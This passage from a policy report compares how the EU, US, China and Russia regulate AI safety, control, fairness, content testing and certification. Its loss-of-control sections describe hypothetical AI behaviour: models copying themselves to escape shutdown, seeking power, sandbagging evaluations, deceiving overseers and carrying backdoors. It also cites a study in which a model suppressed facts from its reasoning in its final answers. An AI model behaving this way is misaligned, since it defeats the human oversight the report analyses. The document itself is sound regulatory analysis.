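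Shadayev's proposal would partly make up for the missing quality test. The hospital would know if the foreign model kept finding tumours that the sovereign one missed, but this would help patients only if the hospital could then act on the foreign model's findings.

On 27 November the ministry announced draft rules for granting the two statuses and opened them to public consultation. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes the proposed procedure. A laboratory first checks that the model fits Russian law and the "cultural context". The developer then applies to the ministry, which examines the documents and asks the security agencies for approval. A government commission makes the final decision, and the ministry enters the model in a public register.

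The drafts also require that the developer of a national model independently control its essential characteristics and be free to retrain it, even in ways that change what it does. This would presumably rule out a product that only passes users' questions to a foreign company's model. In return, developers of both kinds of model would get access to government data, except personal data and legally protected secrets.

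Shadayev expects the first applications in spring 2027, and he expects at least two sovereign models and a larger number of national ones to register. A year earlier, companies had said that no Russian model could meet the criteria. Some developers may have rebuilt their models since, but the government has also relaxed the criteria.

### Can anyone test for it?

Some of the most practical criticism came from the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS), which builds tools for testing AI. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026) spoke at a forum on trusted AI in May, while the trusted category was still in the draft. In *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* ("Developing Secure Software That Implements AI Technologies"), they argued that requirements for trusted systems must match what existing technology can do, and that inspectors need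 tools to check that systems meet them. They said people were already ignoring proposals that had no clear criteria or means of verification.

According to the institute's own roadmap, by May 2026 its testing platform could check whether a model was vulnerable to evasion (inputs altered to fool it), poisoned training data and attacks that extract private information. The platform worked on images, video and tables. Support for classifying text and a test for inputs unlike the training data were still unfinished. The institute had separate benchmarks for language models, including one with about 14,000 questions on history, politics and similar subjects, but a good score on those questions is little evidence of how well a model copes with poisoned data.

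The three specialists have also drafted a national standard for developing AI software securely. It adds two processes to the existing rules for software, one for managing datasets and one for protecting model training. One developer has tried it, and the institute hoped it would be adopted in 2026, a plan described in the slides as optimistic.

A legal deadline creates demand for tests, so a lawmaker could argue that waiting for the tools gives developers little reason to build them. But the EU set its deadlines first and then had to postpone its high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late.

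The criticism applies most strongly to the 2024 decree. A laboratory can test whether a particular kind of attack fools a model, but it can't rule out every possibility of harm. ISP RAS may soon have to do this testing itself, because the November drafts propose it as the laboratory that examines models before they receive sovereign or national status. It therefore has an interest in rules that suit its own tools, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

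## What must an AI system be safe from, and who must be able to control it?

All four governments want AI to stay under control, but their official texts use the idea in three ways:

- **Operator control:** the person running a system can override or stop it. This guards mainly against malfunctions.
- **Human control:** people collectively keep authority over advanced AI, even if a system resists them.
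- **State control:** a government keeps authority over the technology and its supply chain. This guards mainly against foreign suppliers and hostile states.

Suppose a grid company uses an AI agent to balance a region's electricity. The agent adjusts power plants and batteries every few seconds and can disconnect whole districts in an emergency. If the duty engineer presses the stop button and nothing happens, the company has lost operator control. If the agent has also copied itself to servers elsewhere and nobody can shut the copies down, human control has failed too. State control can fail even when the agent works perfectly, for example if a foreign supplier could withdraw it at short notice.

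| | Operator control | Human control | State control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Article 14 of the AI Act | Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Not a requirement for high-risk systems |
| United States | NIST framework | State laws and some federal research | Federal tests of foreign models |
| China | Framework 2.0 and the 2026 agent rules | Framework 2.0 | Policy of "independent and controllable" technology |
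| Russia | Security testing methods | A voluntary ethics code | Law 243-FZ and software rules for critical infrastructure |

### The stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has the most detailed rules on operator control. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, and interpret and overrule its output. That person must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The system must have a stop button or similar control that halts it "in a safe state".

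Those last words matter a great deal on a power grid. Suppose demand is 10,000 megawatts and the agent is drawing 600 of them from batteries when the engineer presses stop. If the button switches the batteries off, the grid loses 6% of its supply at once, and automatic protection may start cutting off customers. A safer design would keep the batteries supplying 600 megawatts and transfer control of them to a conventional controller. If the batteries have 200 megawatt-hours left, the engineer has 20 minutes to start another power plant.

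Article 14 leaves this design to the provider. It requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but doesn't set a time limit for stopping the system or require anyone to approve each action. Like the other rules for high-risk systems, it doesn't apply yet.

NIST's voluntary framework covers many of the same points. Under "safe", it recommends monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour. Its "manage" function adds that someone should be responsible for switching such a system off. "Secure and resilient" would cover a hacker who feeds the agent false demand figures. It also recommends that systems degrade gracefully if necessary. For example, an agent that loses its weather data might fall back on a cruder forecast, which is often better than stopping.

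China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is advisory, unlike Article 14, which is law, but it sounds stricter because it calls for humans to keep the final decision at "critical stages". Read literally, this reserves certain decisions for people, whereas Article 14 lets the machine decide as long as somebody can overrule it. If the agent sends new settings every four seconds, it makes 900 decisions an hour, more than any engineer could approve, so "critical stages" would have to mean something rarer, such as disconnecting a district.

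Russia's security specialists have also made human intervention a requirement in their tests. Basharin's *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ* ("A Method for Testing the Security of AI Systems") sets out 117 requirements, one of which is a human in the loop for high-risk actions. The method builds on an order from the security agency FSTEC, in force since March 2026, that covers how to protect models and data and how to respond to unreliable answers. Limits on agents' autonomy are planned but not yet included, so the method is least developed for the kind of system in the grid example.

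### Functions that nobody declared

A working stop button is little help if the engineer doesn't know there is anything to stop. Russian information security has long been concerned with "undeclared capabilities", which are functions missing from the documentation. For instance, the grid agent might shut down every substation when it receives a particular message. A vulnerability, by contrast, is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose.

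The March 2026 draft of Russia's AI law would have required checks for both in trusted models, along with resistance to outside interference, as Maximenko and Polevaya explain. These checks disappeared from the bill with the rest of the trusted category. Developers of sovereign and national models must still take security measures, but Pepeliaev Group's summary of the final law doesn't mention a check for undeclared capabilities.

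American officials have a similar worry about foreign products. The 2025 mandate of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then known as CAISI, includes looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI. China's first framework also lists backdoors as a risk. In each case, the fear is that the system's developer kept some control over it.

AI makes undeclared capabilities harder to find. An inspector can compare an ordinary program's code with its documentation, but a model's abilities come from training, and even its developer may not know all of them. A model that had learned to deceive its overseers would literally have an undeclared capability, although nobody had hidden it there. A Russian laboratory could therefore study some of the dangers of advanced AI under the long-established heading of undeclared capabilities, but nothing in Maximenko and Polevaya's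 account suggests that the draft was written with this in mind.

### One Chinese word for three kinds of control

Chinese officials use *kekong* (可控), "controllable", for all three kinds of control. CAICT's 2021 white paper uses it to describe a system that people can direct. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 also treats controllability as a property of the technology, alongside safety, reliability and fairness, according to CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) ("AI Risk Governance Report"). The regulator's announcement of Framework 2.0 applies the term to a whole "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem" (translation by Geopolitechs).

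"Controllable" also appears in *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", the standard phrase for technology that foreigners can't cut off. Xi Jinping used it in April 2025 when he called for a Chinese system of AI hardware and software. An imported chip may not be *zizhu kekong* even if it never fails. An English reader who sees "controllable" in a Chinese document therefore needs to check what is being controlled and by whom.

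Russian officials link safety to state control more directly. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the government gained the power to reserve some uses for sovereign and national models to ensure safety in "sensitive" areas such as government information systems. That makes sense if the danger is a foreign supplier, but a Russian model could be just as dangerous as a foreign one if the danger is a bad forecast or an agent that resists shutdown.

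### Losing control of advanced AI

The EU has the most developed official procedure for addressing loss of control. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

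Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could copy itself and escape. Under the Code, it has to:

1. Write scenarios for how people could lose control.
2. Test the model hard enough to bring out its full abilities, while guarding against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.
3. Define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.
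4. Add a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, and report the reasons to the EU's AI Office.

If the risk is unacceptable, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the developer to fix the problem before going ahead. The developer may have to restrict, withhold or recall the model.

The procedure's main weakness is that the developer also defines the tiers. One company might hold back a model that escapes in 1% of tests, while another might release any model that escapes in fewer than 20%. The AI Office can question a developer's reasoning, but the Code sets no common threshold. The Code is also voluntary, although the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks binds developers who don't sign it.

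The experts who chaired the drafting expected these duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced. They urged the Commission to update the threshold.

China's Framework 2.0 describes the danger more vividly. Jiang quotes its warning that AI might one day make sudden leaps in intelligence, replicate itself, acquire outside resources and seek power, with a risk of "vying with humanity for control". The EU's Code also mentions self-replication and power-seeking, so the two documents describe much the same danger.

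The Chinese remedies are much less specific. Sheehan and Singer report that the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These would probably work on a malfunctioning grid agent, but they would do much less against a model that had already copied itself elsewhere, because they would stop only the copy they were connected to. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework also calls for consensus-based guidelines for dealing with catastrophic risks, which suggests that the framework's drafters regard the work as unfinished.

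The clearest binding rule in the United States is in a 2025 California act that applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must cover such risks in their published safety plans, but the state doesn't approve models before release.

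Federal policy has moved away from such a rule. Biden's Order 14110, since revoked, gave a model that could evade human control through deception as an example of the powerful models it covered. CAISI's 2025 mandate names cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. The 2025 Action Plan still calls for research on controlling AI, and in January 2026 CAISI asked for public comment on agents that might cause harm by pursuing the wrong objectives, with no attacker involved. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also mentions loss of control, according to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, but it is not law.

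Russia provides the least material for comparison. The summaries of Law 243-FZ by Pepeliaev Group and by Thotahewage and Tarasenko don't mention loss of human control, and neither does RAPSI's *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026) ("State Duma Passes Law on Sovereign and National AI Models"). Some agency's technical documents may still contain a provision on it. A voluntary ethics code that Russian companies signed in 2021 has a passage on self-improving AI. Under that passage, developers should cooperate against threats from general AI, and the state should control the technology's use.

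The Russian law also defines a large model as one that works towards objectives set by a human. Under a literal reading, the law would stop covering a model that began to pursue its own objectives, just when it became most dangerous. A court would presumably look at what the developer intended, but the definition suggests that lawmakers were not thinking about such a model.

| Text | Which models | What the developer must do | What happens if it doesn't |
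|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess the risk and reduce it; signatories withhold models whose risk is unacceptable | Fines under the Act |
| California's 2025 law | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish plans and report incidents | Civil penalties |
| China's Framework 2.0 | No fixed threshold | Nothing binding; the framework recommends emergency controls | Nothing under the framework |
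| Russia's Law 243-FZ | At least a billion parameters | No loss-of-control duty in the published summaries | No new penalties |

The Russian and EU technical thresholds aren't comparable. Russia's figure of a billion parameters helps to identify general-purpose models, most of which are far too weak to escape anyone's control. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens, or fragments of words, takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations by the usual estimate, less than 1/1,600 of the EU's threshold.

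### The power grid under four sets of rules

The grid company would have different work to do under each regime before it could call its agent controllable.

**In the EU**, the AI Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of electricity. An agent whose failure could black out a city would probably count as one. The developer might object that a recital describes these components as ones the infrastructure can function without, whereas the agent is part of normal operation. If the agent counts, then from December 2027 the engineer must have a safe way to stop it. The developer of the underlying model may already have duties, and the Code lists access to critical infrastructure as a source of systemic risk. Residents who lose power can't use the Act's right to an explanation, because that right doesn't cover infrastructure systems.

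**In the United States**, NIST's advice on shutting the agent down is voluntary, but the company must follow the reliability standards for the main power grid. Federal regulators approve these standards, which require certified human operators in major control rooms and apply whatever software the operators use.

**In China**, Framework 2.0 calls for the engineer to keep the final decision on the most serious actions and to have an emergency control within reach. The 2026 agent rules also require that users keep the final decision. Separate regulations on critical infrastructure require the company to prefer secure and trustworthy products, and to get a security review for any purchase that may affect national security. Most of China's grid belongs to state-owned companies, so the engineer usually works for the state already.

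**In Russia**, the rules on critical infrastructure software matter more than the AI law for now. Maximenko and Polevaya explain that the software must be in a Russian register, and that operators of the most important systems have until 1 January 2030 to move to trusted combinations of hardware and software. For programs on the trusted list, updates need the user's consent and must come from infrastructure inside Russia. This also gives the engineer some operator control, because the supplier can't change the agent's behaviour through an update without the user's consent. From March 2027 the government may also require a Russian model, but none of the criteria for sovereign status requires a stop button.

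### Is loss of control the firmest common ground?

Four rival governments might find it easier to agree about loss of control than about any other AI issue. They can disagree about free speech and discrimination and still all object to an AI that none of them can switch off. No government can expect to win a contest in which the AI stops obeying its owner. The overlap between the EU's Code and China's Framework 2.0 is also too specific to be explained by both happening to use similar diplomatic language.

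But Apollo Research argues that policymakers lack a shared, usable understanding of what loss of control means, and the word "direct" in the EU's definition shows why. Suppose the police tell an AI system to list everyone who attended a peaceful protest, and it refuses. The Code lists disregard for fundamental rights as a form of misalignment, so a European evaluator might think the system had behaved well, while a Chinese official might conclude that it was out of control. The two could still agree that the system must not copy itself or prevent people from shutting it down, but there is much less agreement about whose instructions an AI should follow.

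Duties differ even on shutdown, where all four agree about the danger. The EU can fine a developer that ignores the risk, while China has so far only issued advice. US federal policy consists mostly of research and voluntary testing, and Russia has little beyond a voluntary code.

An operator's ability to intervene in an ordinary system and the danger of weapons knowledge are at least as strong candidates for common ground as loss of control. China, Russia, the EU and the United States all have some text on intervention, though only some of it is binding. The EU's Code, China's Framework 2.0 and CAISI's 2025 mandate all name biological and chemical weapons. The United States tests for these dangers under its current policy, but its position on loss of control is much less settled. Evaluators can also already test whether a model will help with a dangerous experiment, while it is harder to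 show that a model that has always allowed people to shut it down would do so when it mattered.

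## What counts as a fair or acceptable answer?

An AI system is unfair if it gives one group worse results than another without good reason, while an answer is unacceptable if a government doesn't allow it. Hiring software can be unfair without producing an offensive sentence, and a chatbot that treats all users equally can still give them a forbidden answer. All four governments oppose discrimination in broadly similar language, but they differ much more over what a model may say.

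### Two measures of fairness

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through the hiring software from the earlier sections. It shortlists 300 men and 210 women, so it rejects 70% of the men and 79% of the women. Suppose also that 400 of the men and 280 of the women, including everyone on the shortlist, meet the employer's definition of "qualified".

The software shortlisted 75% of the qualified applicants of each sex, so it looks fair if fairness means giving qualified people the same chance, but unfair if it means selecting men and women at the same rate. It can't satisfy both measures while shortlisting only qualified people, because a larger share of the men count as qualified.

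A lot then depends on what "qualified" means. If the employer requires ten years of work without a break, many women who took time off to raise children won't qualify, even if they would do the job well. None of the four governments chooses between the two measures in its main AI texts, so the answer has to come from discrimination law.

### Hiring software that rejects more women

In the EU, discrimination law already covers this case. A neutral-looking rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require the software's developer to examine the data for bias. This may help the applicant, whose biggest practical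 problem is that she sees her own rejection but not the other 1,999 results.

American law has a similar rule called disparate impact. Under a rule of thumb federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of it. The women's rate here is 21% and the men's is 30%, a ratio of 0.7, so the employer would have to show that its criteria were necessary for the business. However, in April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The statute hasn't changed, so rejected women can still sue, but they can expect much less help from federal agencies. NIST's criterion, "fair, with harmful bias managed", is voluntary and has no numerical limit.

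China's law on women's rights, revised in 2022, bars employers from reserving most jobs for men or asking women whether they plan to have children. Prosecutors can bring public interest cases. The law works best against open discrimination. Chinese statutes don't clearly define indirect discrimination, so a gap in shortlisting rates would be a weaker basis for a claim than in Europe. The 2023 generative AI measures probably wouldn't help either, because they cover services offered to the public, not tools that employers use internally.

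Russia's Labour Code forbids employers to refuse someone a job because of her sex. An applicant can demand written reasons, and the employer must give them within seven working days, which is faster than anything in the AI Act. But if the employer replied that other candidates had more continuous experience, she might be unable to challenge the refusal further, because Russian law has no well-developed test for indirect discrimination. Law 243-FZ doesn't cover a small model that only ranks applicants.

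Experiments suggest that language models can show gender bias in hiring, but not always against the same gender. Wilson and Caliskan, in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), used three language models to match more than 500 CVs with 500 job descriptions, varying the names. The models significantly favoured women's names in only 11% of the tests. Rozado, in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), asked 22 chatbots to choose between a man and a woman for 70 occupations. They chose the woman about 57% of the time and also tended to prefer whichever candidate came first in the prompt. The models in the first study measure how similar two texts are, while developers have usually trained chatbots further, often to avoid offensive or biased answers. A regulator who tested only for bias against women would miss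 the chatbots' preferences for women and for the first candidate.

### Washington's two principles

American rules on acceptable answers apply to the models the federal government buys. The Trump administration's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319, 2025) says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It nevertheless presents the new rules as a way to promote "trustworthy AI".

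The order sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

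The administration could cite some embarrassing failures, such as an image generator that plainly erred by changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. But the order also counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model ideological, while NIST's framework tells organisations to manage systemic and human-cognitive bias. A vendor that followed NIST's advice closely might wonder whether its documentation would now count against it.

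The order lets vendors comply with the ban on built-in judgments by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user's question), specifications or test results. A model with an openly stated political slant might therefore satisfy the second principle, although its factual answers would still have to be true.

The budget office explained how to apply the order in a memorandum of December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things:

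- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model, the system or its data;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency can ask the vendor for more if the planned use calls for it, especially if the public will use the model. It can request the vendor's own bias tests, such as a comparison of the model's answers to matching questions about two political parties. It can also ask what changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. The memorandum doesn't set a passing score. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply its requirements to those systems where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

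Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors assess their own products. An agency sees scores from the benchmarks that a company chooses to run, and users' complaints go to the company. Hickok also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. This overstates the problem, because a model can search for sources and check an answer against them. The memorandum also lets agencies ask for features that make a model cite its sources.

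Hickok's evidence on enforcement is stronger. Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points used by Holocaust deniers, yet federal agencies kept using it. Hickok's organisation had joined a coalition complaining about Grok, so this account isn't neutral. Still, the memorandum requires changes to existing contracts only where practicable, or before an agency extends them. xAI's 18-month contract began in September 2025, so its original terms could apply until about March 2027.

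In October 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the US government, issued a contract clause that mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan judgments. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend the model at any time. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers purchases in which the language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours.

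The Pentagon kept the original wording. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), a 20 October memo requires compliance with the two principles and provides template contract language that buyers can adapt to the risk.

Under the order, a vendor that doesn't fix a violation in reasonable time pays for removing its model. The new clause caps this payment at 25% of the value of the affected order, Will reports, so a company that had sold $4 million of chatbot access would owe at most $1 million. It could still sell the same model to everyone else.

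### China's exam for chatbots

Chinese officials have defined acceptable content in terms that a company can count. The national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, its basic security requirements for generative AI services, in early 2024. GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard on the same subject, took effect in November 2025 and largely follows the same approach.

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five categories:

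- **Core socialist values (8 risks):** the political content that the 2023 measures forbid, as well as terrorism, violence and obscenity.
- **Discrimination (9):** by the eight characteristics that the AI Safety Governance Framework also names, or by any other.
- **Commercial violations (5):** such as breaches of intellectual property and trade secrets.
- **Other people's rights (7):** such as privacy, reputation and physical or mental health.
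- **Accuracy and reliability (2):** for services with special security needs, such as medical advice.

The provider has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two categories. It also needs two smaller banks, one of questions that the model should refuse and one of questions that it should answer. The main tests in TC260-003 are as follows:

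| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the general questions | 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

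Without the last row, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history, culture and heroes, and a chatbot that refused 16 out of 300 of them would fail. The ideal model therefore talks readily about Chinese politics in the approved way and declines to discuss a limited set of subjects.

The discrimination tests assess only what a model says. A chatbot could answer every question about gender acceptably and still rank women's CVs below men's, because nobody has to compare the rankings. The general test has a 90% pass mark, so a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, including some about politics, and still pass, although the 2023 measures forbid such content altogether.

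The provider can run the tests itself or hire someone else, and it needs the results for its filing with the internet regulator. Passing is therefore a step toward offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, whereas in the United States it only helps a provider win a government contract.

### Russia's values test

Russia is preparing a test similar in content to China's, but with consequences closer to those of the American test. Only developers seeking sovereign or national status under Law 243-FZ will have to take it.

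The "traditional values" in that law come from Presidential Decree 809 of 2022, which lists patriotism, strong families, mercy, justice, collectivism and historical memory, among others. SecurityLab's *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности* (2026) ("Russian AI Models Will Have to Pass a Test of Traditional Values") describes an August version of the plan. Developers would first test their own models. One of several accredited laboratories would then check the results and try to break the model's restrictions with malicious instructions. The main unsolved problem was how to measure ideas such as justice and historical memory.

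CNews' *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ* (2026) ("Yandex Is Creating a Test for AI") reports that Yandex, the technology company behind one of Russia's main language models, proposed a national test to the government that month. It would consist of tasks with reference answers, which officials could use to compare different models. Nobody had decided who would be responsible for the content. The industry suggested a joint commission of officials, companies and experts, so developers would help write the test for their own models.

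The draft rules of November 2026 would replace the several laboratories with one, the Institute for System Programming, funded from the federal budget. According to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей* (2026) ("The Digital Ministry Has Drafted Rules for Checking AI Models"), a developer would have to disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, confirm that its servers are in Russia, and give the laboratory unlimited access to the model through an API. The laboratory would then compare the model's answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as judges. The rules are due to take effect on 1 March 2027.

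The test tasks would be public, and officials would update them at most once a year. Publishing the tasks helps accountability because critics could see exactly which answers the state wants, but it makes the test a worse measure because a developer could train its model on those tasks and pass without changing how it answers anything else. The result could also depend on the AI judge. Two AI judges may score the same answer differently on whether it shows enough respect for historical memory, and a small change to a judge's instructions could change the result.

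Sostav reports that a model must pass the test to gain sovereign or national status, which brings priority access to state support. If the government makes such models compulsory in schools or hospitals, a developer that refuses the test will lose much more than it does today.

### One war, four sets of rules

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Who started the war in Ukraine in February 2022, and have Russian soldiers killed civilians?" The chatbot answers that Russia invaded, and that UN investigators have documented killings of civilians by Russian forces.

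The EU's AI Act has no rule against this answer or a pro-Russian one. Other laws set some limits. Several member states make it a crime to deny the Holocaust, and EU sanctions have banned broadcasts by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik since 2022. The bans are difficult to apply to chatbots. In *Talking Points* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots 300 questions in five European languages about the war, and about 18% of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources.

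In the United States, no federal rule governs what a private chatbot says about the war, and the First Amendment would make such a rule very hard to defend. If an agency had bought the chatbot, the answer would fit the truth-seeking principle well. A harder question for Washington is who won the 2020 presidential election. The court rulings and certified results are consistent, but the president still disputes the outcome, and the official who judges the model's truthfulness works for him.

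China's test standards don't mention Ukraine. The government avoids calling the war an invasion, so a cautious company might prefer an answer that describes both sides' positions, but it would be unlikely to forbid the whole subject. If the user asked instead about the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, most companies would probably list it among the questions the model should refuse.

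In Russia, the answer could break the law. Since March 2022, the criminal code has punished "knowingly false" information about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison, and courts have applied it to people who described killings of civilians. A model that gave this answer would very probably fail the planned check for compliance with Russian law, even without the decree's reference to historical memory.

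The same true answer is therefore lawful in the EU, consistent with the rules for American agencies, uncomfortable in China and dangerous in Russia. In China, Russia and the United States, the hardest question is about the government's own conduct. The EU is an exception because it has no single official line to protect.

### Do the rules show in what models say?

Researchers have found clear political differences between models from different countries. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked 17 models to describe about 4,000 political figures in English and Chinese, then asked each model how favourable its description was. They later extended the work to all six official UN languages. Models tended to describe critics of China more favourably in English than in Chinese, and Western and Chinese models differed even in the same language.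 American models also differed from one another on subjects such as inclusion and inequality.

Putin has made a similar claim about models trained on "alien values", which TV Rain quotes as an argument for Russian control. Buyl and colleagues' results support the premise that models carry values across borders, but not the conclusion that a government should choose those values. The researchers also warned against political use of the technology.

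*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from the West, China and Russia in the six UN languages. It separated "hard" censorship, such as refusals and error messages, from "soft" censorship, in which a model answers but leaves out or plays down important facts. Both kinds appeared in models from all three places, mostly on subjects that mattered to the provider's home audience. The Russian models were moderating their answers well before anyone had drafted a values test, so refusals in a future study would not by themselves show that the test had an effect.

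Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about China. They repeatedly asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gaps were smaller on less sensitive questions, as one would expect if the content rules were having an effect. The models they tested are now old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones. American government testers have also looked for official Chinese narratives in Chinese models, as a later section explains.

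In the United States, bias is harder to measure because there is no list of forbidden answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), showed answers from 24 models to about 10,000 Americans. On 18 of the 30 political questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left, and asking the models to be neutral made them seem less slanted. The study came out two months before the executive order, so it can't show whether the order changed anything. It also measures only what readers perceive, and an accurate answer may seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts.

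None of these comparisons proves that a rule caused an answer. A Chinese model may avoid a subject because censors had already removed it from the Chinese internet, and therefore from the training data. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse, or put a separate filter between the model and the user. The developer may be more cautious than the law requires, since an unnecessary refusal is much less risky for a company than a forbidden answer. Testing more Chinese models doesn't separate these causes, because their developers all use similar data and answer to the same regulator. The cause of a false answer can also be unclear. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist, which could be deliberate misdirection or an ordinary error.

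Comparing a model's answers in different languages can partly distinguish missing data from deliberate intervention. If missing data were the main cause, a Chinese model should do much better in English, where plenty of uncensored material exists. Pan and Xu found that the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, which suggests deliberate intervention. This isn't conclusive, because a developer may also filter the English data.

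In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara gave DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared the reasoning it wrote before answering with its final answers. Sensitive facts often appeared in the reasoning but were missing from the answer or reworded in it. Missing training data can't explain why a model omits facts it has just written down. But the result doesn't show who wanted the omissions, since a company might train a model this way to pass the refusal test or to avoid any subject that might attract the regulator's attention.

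## Who decides that a system is trustworthy, and on what evidence?

Before people rely on an AI system, its developer, a private assessor, a regulator or a security agency may check it. Who checks it affects what counts as evidence, because a security agency looks for ways to break into a system, while a medical regulator looks for harm to patients.

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to advise its triage nurses, who decide which patients a doctor sees first. The model reads a nurse's notes on a patient's symptoms and suggests how urgent the case is. The developer tested it on 2,000 past cases, and it recognised 94 of the 100 true emergencies among them. With so few emergencies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 97%, so the model might miss between 3 and 12 of every 100 emergencies. A test with 1,000 emergencies and the same success rate would narrow the range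 to about 92% to 95%. Someone has to decide whether the smaller test is good enough.

### The European Union: paperwork before sale

The AI Act requires providers to complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. This procedure has two main versions.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers assess their own systems, without outside involvement, for most uses on the high-risk list, including hiring and credit scoring. They check that their quality management system meets the Act's rules, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, and that their design process and plans for monitoring the product match that documentation.

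The second involves a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a national authority has approved to assess products. It examines the same documents, can ask for more evidence or run its own tests, and then grants or refuses a certificate. Some biometric systems need this assessment unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. AI in products that already required an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, also needs it.

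In both cases, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the product and keeps the documentation for ten years. For most listed uses, it also registers the system in a public database, with a description, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. The public doesn't get the full technical documentation. The CE marking is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product complies, sometimes backed by a notified body's certificate, though a patient might think it means that a government laboratory tested the product.

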